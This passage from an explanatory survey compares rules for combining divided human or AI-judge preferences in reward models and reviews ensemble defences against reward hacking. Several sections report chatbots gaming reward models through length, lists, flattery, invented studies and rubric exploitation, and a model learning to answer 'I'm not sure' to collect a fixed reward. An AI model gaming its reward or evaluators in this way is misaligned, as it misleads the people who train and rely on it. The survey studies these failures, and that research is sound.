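These results cover how reward models score existing pairs of answers, not how a chatbot behaves after training on the scores. The disagreement was also between two instructions, not two groups of people, and the safe answer to a jailbreak is known in advance. When people's aims conflict, a low quantile can favour the wrong answer. In the 60 to 40 example, suppose each rater's less-preferred answer is worth 0. A bell curve fitted to Y has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so its low quantile is −7.4, compared with −0.5 for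 X. The cautious rule would therefore reject Y, although nobody gets less than 0 from it. Y's spread comes from a large benefit to some people, but the fitted bell curve implies a risk of large harm. Developers also subtract spread to guard against errors in a reward model, but here the spread reflects differences between raters.

### Maximising average benefit

The best argument for maximising average benefit is that it counts everyone equally and considers how much each person stands to gain. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the raters would choose Y in the 60 to 40 example. But under this rule a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

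It also requires a measure of how strongly people feel. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked raters how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. Five raters gave these values for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and reported that this took only about 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing a winner. Nearly everyone would vote for correcting a spelling mistake and for removing dangerous medical advice, but the values can also show that the second change matters far more.

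Whitfill and Slocum wanted to help a single developer decide which prompts matter most, not to weigh one person's benefit against another's. They divided each rater's values by that rater's own standard deviation. This puts people with different budgets on a common scale, but it also removes any sign that one person cares more than another about chatbot answers in general. In the 60 to 40 example, this could remove the difference that makes Y better.

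Votes carry some information about the strength of people's preferences if people choose inconsistently, because they are more likely to waver when the difference between two answers matters little to them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry rule with a consistency parameter β. If one answer benefits a person by d more than the other answer does, on a scale from 0 to 1, that person chooses it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

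In the 60 to 40 example, with the gains rescaled to 0.1 and 1, this rule gives X 60 percent of the votes if β is 100, because people then almost always choose the answer that benefits them more. If β is 1, the majority chooses X only 52 percent of the time, while the minority chooses Y 73 percent of the time. X's share falls to 42 percent, so the vote favours Y, which has the higher average benefit.

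How much benefit a developer can lose by learning from votes therefore depends on β. Brodkey and colleagues build on a proof by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang that the best possible method can guarantee an average benefit within a factor of

(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

of the highest achievable with one fixed mix of answers. The factor is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.07 for β = 4 and 5.0 for β = 10, and it keeps growing as people become more consistent. An AI judge's inconsistency can't stand in for people's, because it depends partly on the model and the sampling temperature.

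### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a chatbot by how well it serves the group it serves worst, so that a minority can't lose simply because it is small. The paper also proves that a single reward must leave a group less well served than it could have been, by a margin that grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

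Their method first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's votes, retrains each model on its assigned raters' votes, and repeats. It then trains the chatbot, updating it at each step to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80 percent of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews without regard to length, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two aims are easy to reconcile, so the test doesn't show what happens when satisfying one group means failing the other.

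A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a chat model, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 66.8 and 70.4 percent accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 71.6 percent for the majority and 42.0 percent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained chatbots with the original Tulu2-7B on three pairs of groups. By the smaller group's standards, a chatbot trained on a single reward from the ten-to-one data won 45 to 46 percent of comparisons, while their chatbot won 56 to 60 percent. But their method had learned its groups from an even mix of raters. A chatbot trained on a single reward from an even mix won 52 to 54 percent, so more than half of the improvement may have come from balancing the data. Each test also used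 only 50 prompts.

The rule's deeper problem is that it has to compare how well off the groups are. In the 60 to 40 example, if each person's less-preferred answer is worth 0, giving X with probability x is worth x to the majority and 10(1−x) to the minority. The worse-off group does best when x is 10/11, so the chatbot should give X 91 percent of the time. If Y is instead worth 0 to everyone, and X is worth 1 to the majority and −10 to the minority, the chatbot should never give X. The votes and strengths of preference are the same in both cases, and only the minority's starting point differs. Comparisons between answers measure how much more a group benefits from one answer than from the other, but not the group's starting point, so we can't tell from the data which group is worst off.

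The rule also ignores group size, so a group of 1 percent has as much influence as a group of 60 percent. This may be right if the smaller group faces serious harm, but not if it has an unusual taste in formatting, so someone has to decide which groups count.

### A set of rewards in the same proportions as raters

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several rewards instead of one, with weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the rewards that favour the first answer have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. It is approximately calibrated, or ε-calibrated, if the squared difference between the total weight and the share, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers, is at most ε.

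A developer trains a separate chatbot on each reward. The developer can then have the chatbots answer users in proportion to their weights, show several answers side by side, or let users choose among the chatbots. The best argument for this approach is that it preserves disagreement through training. Training on a single reward can nearly erase a 60 to 40 split, but with two chatbots weighted 0.6 and 0.4, the split remains even if each chatbot becomes completely one-sided.

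The set can be small. If we pick k people at random and give each person's preferences a weight of 1/k, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1−p)/k, where p is the share of all people who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k). At least one set of k rewards must do as well as this average, so 25 rewards are enough for an ε of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. The proof shows that such a set exists but not how to find it from votes. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

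Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can drop rewards that clash with most people's preferences without losing much calibration. This guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In HelpSteer2, an average of 74 percent of raters sided with the majority on each pair, so any reward must disagree with a random rater at least 26 percent of the time. With an ε of 0.01, a reward would count as extreme enough to drop only if it disagreed with raters more than 82 percent of the time.

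In practice, they build the set one model at a time, training the first reward model on the vote shares and each new one on the remaining error, then readjusting all the weights. They tested sets of up to eight models, each based on Llama 3 8B, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM. In PersonalLLM, the "votes" come from ten reward models rather than people. On new prompts, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single reward that always picks one answer. The gains levelled off at around six models.

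Predicting the majority answer with certainty is an easy standard to beat. On a pair that divides people 60 to 40, it has a squared error of 0.16, while predicting 50 percent for every pair would have an error of 0.01. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts a probability, so it could match the shares with a single reward. The comparison makes sense for chatbots that training has made one-sided, but it doesn't show that several rewards predict disagreement better than one.

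Halpern and colleagues also used each reward to rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed. When a prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the answers ranked highest by five rewards varied in tone and emphasis, but all were cautious. Different rankings don't prove that the rewards represent different groups of people, since each later reward was trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Halpern and colleagues don't aim to recover real groups, because many different populations could produce the same vote shares.

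The next table applies each rule to the 60 to 40 example, with everyone's less-preferred answer worth 0.

| Rule | How often the chatbot gives X | Benefit to the 60 percent | Benefit to the 40 percent | Average benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote or Borda count | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Highest average benefit | 0% | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Worst-off group | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
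| Same proportions as votes | 60% | 0.6 | 4 | 1.96 |
| Each user chooses | depends on the user | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

If the chatbot matched the proportions by picking answers at random, only 52 percent of users would get the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60 percent if it always gave X. Letting users choose removes the conflict only where one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. It wouldn't resolve a dispute about whether a chatbot should help with something that might harm a third party. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reproducing the population's views.

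### Giving different groups different answers

Brodkey and colleagues tested a method for serving known groups separately. It learns from one comparison per person and gives each user a mix of answers based on the user's groups, which may overlap. The goal is that no fixed mix of answers would beat the chatbot's by much in a vote within any group.

Their human data came from 3,369 people who each rated the same four coffees. The researchers turned some people's ratings into votes for training and used other people's ratings to measure benefit. They looked at the whole population and at groups defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. For each group, they divided the benefit of the group's best fixed mix of coffees by the benefit the group actually got. A ratio of 1 means the group did as well as it would have with that mix, and higher ratios are worse.

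| Method | Worst group, coffee | Worst group, AI ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers depend on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| One policy for everyone, learned from votes | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Learning one policy for everyone left the worst-served coffee group worse off than serving the four coffees at random. Knowing the groups fixed this, but the improvement over random serving was small. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment, after looking at some of the data.

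Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the AI ratings by scoring six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. The ratings show that the method works when groups differ in a known way, but they don't show that real people differ in that way. Serving explanations at random did badly here partly because two of the six were wrong.

In both experiments, the simulated raters always voted for the option they had rated higher, so the votes contained no information about how strongly they preferred it. The general guarantee provides no assurance in that case. But Brodkey and colleagues prove that the loss nearly disappears within a group whose members share a favourite answer, provided the chatbot is allowed to give that answer often enough. Knowing who disagrees can therefore partly replace knowing how strongly they disagree. If a developer could tell which users belong to the 40 percent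 in the example, it wouldn't matter whether those users gain 1 unit or 10 from Y.

### What AI votes leave out

The rules differ in how much they require a developer to know beyond the vote share on each item.

| Rule | Who disagrees | How strongly | Whether the same people disagree across items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote or Borda count | no | no | no |
| Highest average benefit | no | yes, on a scale shared by everyone | no |
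| Worst-off group | yes | yes, and each group's starting point | yes |
| Rewards in the same proportions as votes | no | no | only if each reward should represent real people |
| Different answers for different groups | yes | little, if members of a group agree | yes |

The last column matters because the same vote shares can lead to very different outcomes for individuals over time. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of two questions, and the chatbot follows the majority both times. If the same 40 percent lose each time, they get the answer they want on neither question. If different people lose each time, 80 percent of people get their way once and 20 percent get it twice. A judge that matched the human split on both questions would produce the same vote shares in either case.

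Repeated runs of one judge can't show which case applies. Runs aren't linked from one question to the next, so the third run on each question doesn't represent a single person whose views a developer could follow. The members of a panel stay the same across questions, but each is a model with its own training, and nothing links it to a particular group of people. Personas also stay the same, but they often shift a model's ratings in ways that don't match the groups they describe.

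A developer could use an AI judge to predict how much each group would gain from each answer. Checking those predictions would require ratings from members of those groups.

Human data can show more about how raters differ if researchers record who gave each judgment. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a separate reward for every rater, each a different weighting of a few shared reward functions. This is possible only because the data link each rater's votes. When those links are missing, asking each person to compare more answers may help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that learning about hidden differences between raters requires judgments on three answers at a time. One person's ranking of three answers shows which preferences occur together in the same person, which separate votes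 on pairs from different people can't show.

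## Reward model ensembles: subtracting disagreement from the reward

A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores can raise them by giving better answers, or by giving answers that the reward model overrates, and researchers call this second way reward hacking. One defence is to score each answer with several reward models, known as an ensemble, and lower the reward when their scores disagree. This treats disagreement as a warning that the reward may be wrong, but disagreement can also reflect raters who want different things, and the scores alone don't show which is the cause.

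### Why high scores deserve suspicion

Training favours the answers that a reward model scores highest, and some of those scores are high because of errors. If 32 answers are equally good and the model's errors on them follow a bell curve, it will overrate the top-scoring answer by about two standard deviations on average. When the members of an ensemble make different mistakes, the spread of their scores indicates how large the errors may be, so a high score deserves less trust when the spread is wide.

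*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A chatbot can learn to exploit the bias, which depends on features such as length or flattery, but not the noise, which changes each time the judge scores an answer.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining an ensemble's scores:

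- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty

Averaging the members' scores gives little protection if one member greatly overrates an answer, but using the lowest score protects the chatbot as long as at least one member doesn't overrate that answer.

The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of people, to label pairs of answers. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters.

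The first experiment used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing by the mean eventually led to overoptimisation, where the ensemble's score keeps rising but the large model's score falls. The other two rules avoided this.

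In reinforcement learning, training on the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its members' scores reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers. With noisy labels, the variance among members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the chatbot was trained on the mean score, but only 20 percent with the variance penalty.

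These experiments were designed so that every disagreement was an error. The large model gave each answer one score, which was treated as true, and randomly flipped labels simulated differences between raters. The results therefore support penalizing disagreement to guard against mistakes, but they don't show what the penalty does when raters have different values.

### Errors that every member shares

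In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data to test whether more varied ensembles work better. They trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch and turned each into five reward models. Some ensembles combined reward models built on different versions, while others combined reward models built on the same one.

A Bradley–Terry model learns only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one member of the ensemble might score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another does, even if the two agree on how the answers compare. To remove this spread first, the researchers added a training term that kept all scores near zero.

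The ensembles and a single reward model were each used to pick the best of several Reddit summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with the starting model's summary. It scored the pick higher 90 percent of the time for the varied ensemble, 87.3 percent for the less varied one and 85.3 percent for the single reward model. The rule for combining an ensemble's scores mattered less. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, subtracting a standard deviation from the mean helped slightly with some smaller models, and taking the lowest score generally did worse than the other rules.

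Even the varied ensembles failed when all members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained on summary quality, and left out numbers when it was trained on factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the models towards kinds of answer that were rare in the data, and that all the ensemble members made similar wrong guesses about these answers. The spread of their scores was therefore small where the reward was most misleading.

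Afrin and Shihab prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) that no calculation on the scores alone can detect errors that every judge shares. If every judge overrates an answer by 3 points, its scores match those of an answer that really is 3 points better. Adding judges doesn't help either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a growing ensemble with a shared bias leads to the same chatbot as training directly on the biased average.

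Afrin and Shihab also used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the models' mean score gave a correct answer on 12 problems, while choosing by their lowest score and choosing with a penalty for spread each did so on 13. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 problems, so all three rules chose a wrong answer on most of the problems where a correct one was available.

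### Tests with AI judges and rubrics

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler use of disagreement in *Judging the Judges*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on scores from two AI judges that graded its answers against a rubric. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If the judges' scores for an answer differed by more than a set amount, the researchers replaced its reward with the group's average, so training pushed the model neither towards that answer nor away from it. A penalty would have pushed the model away from the answer.

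They also tried giving more weight to the more confident judge, measuring confidence by how concentrated its probabilities were across the five possible scores. The table shows the trained models' scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
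| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Dropping disputed answers raised both pairs' scores above the best single judge's. GPT-4o-mini both supplied some of the rewards and graded the test, but the best method also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with an answer key, the best method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that could be due to chance.

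The HealthBench gain may also be partly due to chance. In a test on 1,000 of the prompts, the model trained with Gemini and DeepSeek as judges scored 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2 percent dropped and 0.330 with 5 percent dropped. Dropping 2 percent of the answers is unlikely to lower the score that much, so scores probably vary a good deal between training runs. The published HealthBench intervals account only for the choice of test prompts. Dropping disputed answers also failed in one case, when DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini were the judges and there was no confidence weighting. The model then scored 0.295, well below its score with either judge alone.

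Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, explicitly used predicted human disagreement to train a chatbot. They told AI judges to speak for a diverse population and rate a text's beauty as a range between 1 and 100, using a wider range if people would disagree strongly. They then multiplied the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of its range, which kept the chatbot closer to its starting behaviour where the range was wide.

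Rewards varied less across 80 training runs with the new method than across 80 with the standard one. But the "true" reward in this test was the midpoint of the same judge's range, so the result doesn't show that quality improved by any independent standard. The new method may also have made rewards steadier simply by limiting training, because it strengthens the KL penalty when the judge's range is wide. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 20²/12, or about 33, which makes the penalty 33 times as strong as in the standard method.

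The main results of all four training studies, two from 2023 and two more recent, come from scoring by other models or against an answer key, so they don't show whether people would prefer the chatbots trained with a disagreement penalty.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show which errors a panel of judges could expose. They trained a model on rubric scores from one judge and checked its progress with three stronger ones. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge on medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39 percent of the rubric items it newly credited early in training and 65 percent later. A panel that included the stronger judges would have disagreed about those items, so penalizing disagreement could have helped. Using a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the rate between 15 and 21 percent without a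 penalty.

Even with the better judge, AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The judges on a panel could all miss this problem if they use the same rubric.

### Five judgments of two answers

Suppose a user asks how to lose weight quickly. Answer A gives general advice, and answer B sets out a strict diet. Five judgments score A at 7 each and B at 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5. B's mean is 8, its variance is (4 + 4 + 4 + 9 + 9)/5 = 6, and its standard deviation is about 2.45. B leads by 1 point on average, so subtracting more than about 0.41 (1/2.45) standard deviations from each answer's mean puts A ahead.

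| Rule | A | B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 7 | 8 | B |
| Median | 7 | 10 | B |
| Lowest score | 7 | 5 | A |
| Mean minus 0.25 standard deviations | 7 | 7.39 | B |
| Mean minus 1 standard deviation | 7 | 5.55 | A |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how the rules are related. They propose the reward

−β log(average of e^(−R/β))

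where R is each score and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For B, both versions fall to 7 when β is about 3.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the KL penalty's coefficient by default. That coefficient is often far below 1, and the bell-curve version can then give a reward far below every judgment. With β at 0.1, it gives B a reward of 8 − 6/0.2 = −22, although no judgment was below 5. The original formula gives 5.09. Five scores also estimate variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71 percent even if the scores follow a bell curve.

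These calculations can't settle how large the penalty should be, or whether there should be one, because that depends on why B's scores differ.

### If the judge is noisy

If the five scores come from repeated runs of one erratic judge, B's mean is uncertain by about 2.45/√5, or 1.1 points, which is more than its lead over A. The remedy is to score B more times, and about 24 runs in total would reduce the uncertainty to half a point.

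A penalty based on the standard deviation is a poor remedy because the standard deviation doesn't shrink as the developer adds runs. After a thousand runs, the developer would know B's mean almost exactly but would still subtract about 2.45 points for each standard deviation in the penalty.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes giving more runs to the items whose scores vary most. *Thomson* (2026) describes a check to run before training that compares the variation in a judge's repeated scores of one answer with the differences between answers. If the noise is as large as the real differences in quality, an answer one standard deviation above average still scores above average about 84 percent of the time. Training on such scores is slower, but the errors don't consistently favour any kind of answer.

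### If the answer fools some judges

Now suppose B cites a medical study that doesn't exist. Two judges notice and give it 5, the score it deserves, but the other three miss the error and give it 10. The mean of 8 is too high, and more runs wouldn't correct it. A penalty for disagreement makes the chatbot less likely to learn that inventing studies raises its score.

But the low scores aren't always correct. The two judges might have mistaken a real study for a fake, and the penalty would then discourage a good answer. And if the study were fake but all five judges believed it was real, B would get five 10s and no penalty.

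*OSReward* (2026), which tests AI judges of computer-use agents, found that rerunning the same judge changed 6 to 9 percent of its verdicts. Adding more judges and counting votes didn't help, even though at least one judge in the pool was right 99 percent of the time. If each verdict was simply "success" or "failure", the judges disagreed in nearly every case where the majority was wrong, but their disagreement didn't show which judge was right.

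### If people would stay divided

Finally, suppose the judges' ratings accurately match those of real people. Everyone rates A at 7, while 60 percent of people would always rate B at 10 and the other 40 percent would always rate it at 5. More runs would show the same split, and there is no error to correct. Subtracting more than 0.41 standard deviations from the mean rating puts B below A, which is then a decision to favour the less controversial answer.

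Choosing A lowers the score by 3 points for each person in the majority and raises it by 2 points for each person in the minority. If a point means the same to everyone, the average falls by 1. Whether that is a good trade depends on the reason for the low scores. Caution is right if the diet could seriously harm people with an eating disorder, but if the minority merely dislikes strict plans, the majority gives up a much better answer for a small gain to others.

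Penalizing spread is a crude way to be cautious because it doesn't distinguish harm from dislike. If judges could score serious harm as −10, B's mean would fall to 2 and A would win without a penalty. Developers worried about harm could have judges score its severity directly, or could reject any answer that poses a serious risk to some users.

A penalty for disagreement can also lower an answer's reward because some of its scores are high. Suppose answer C gets 7, 7, 7, 10 and 10. Nobody rates it below A. Its mean is 8.2 and its standard deviation is 1.47, so subtracting a full standard deviation gives C a reward of 6.73, which is below A's. A rule that penalizes only scores below the mean, like the risk-averse mean used to compare chat answers, would still choose C.

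Training with this penalty over many prompts could make a chatbot bland and evasive. A direct answer to a contested question will often divide people more than a platitude or a polite refusal, so it would receive a larger penalty. None of the training studies measured this effect.

The penalty may not protect minorities reliably either. It works only where the judges disagree, and AI judges often vote almost unanimously on moral questions that split people. In those cases the penalty subtracts little, and the reward follows the judges' shared preference.

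### Dropping, asking and referring

Liu and colleagues dropped disputed answers from training, which avoids favoring any one judge. If people are divided, the chatbot mostly keeps whatever tendency it already had. But dropping answers loses information, and Liu and colleagues warn that it could discard a case where one judge correctly detects a danger that the others miss. Using the lowest score would preserve that judge's assessment.

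A chatbot can also learn to say that it is unsure or that people disagree. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) rewards a model for stating a level of confidence that matches how human raters divide, which encourages it to report disagreement accurately instead of avoiding it. A fixed reward for expressing doubt is riskier, as *UCPO* (2026) shows. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I'm not sure" 0.5. A model that is right only 10 percent of the time averages 0.1 when it answers, so it may learn to say "I'm not sure" almost every time and stop trying to find the answer.

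Asking the user a question works well when the best answer depends on facts about that user. If the chatbot could find out who would rate the strict diet at 10, it could give them B and everyone else A. The average rating would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, compared with 8 for always giving B. The question is worth asking if the time and annoyance lower the average rating by less than 0.8 points. But AI judges may discourage such questions, because the judge in Zhang and colleagues' study usually preferred answers that didn't ask for clarification.

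Developers can instead send disputed answers to a better judge. To save compute, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a reward model for most comparisons and a stronger AI judge only when the reward model is unsure. The stronger judge may correct mistakes, but on a question that divides people, it only replaces several verdicts with one.

Human reviewers are a better check when the judges disagree about a fact. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that no single model reliably matched the final label on citations that divided AI judges, and concluded that human review is essential. If people may also disagree, two reviewers aren't enough, because they could easily agree by chance and make a lasting dispute look settled.

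To catch shared errors, reviewers also need to see some answers on which the judges agree. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose using a small number of expert labels to correct the AI judge before training. Their method takes the later training into account when choosing answers for experts to label, instead of sampling them from the original model. This reduced reward hacking in tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users), while labelling the original model's answers did not.
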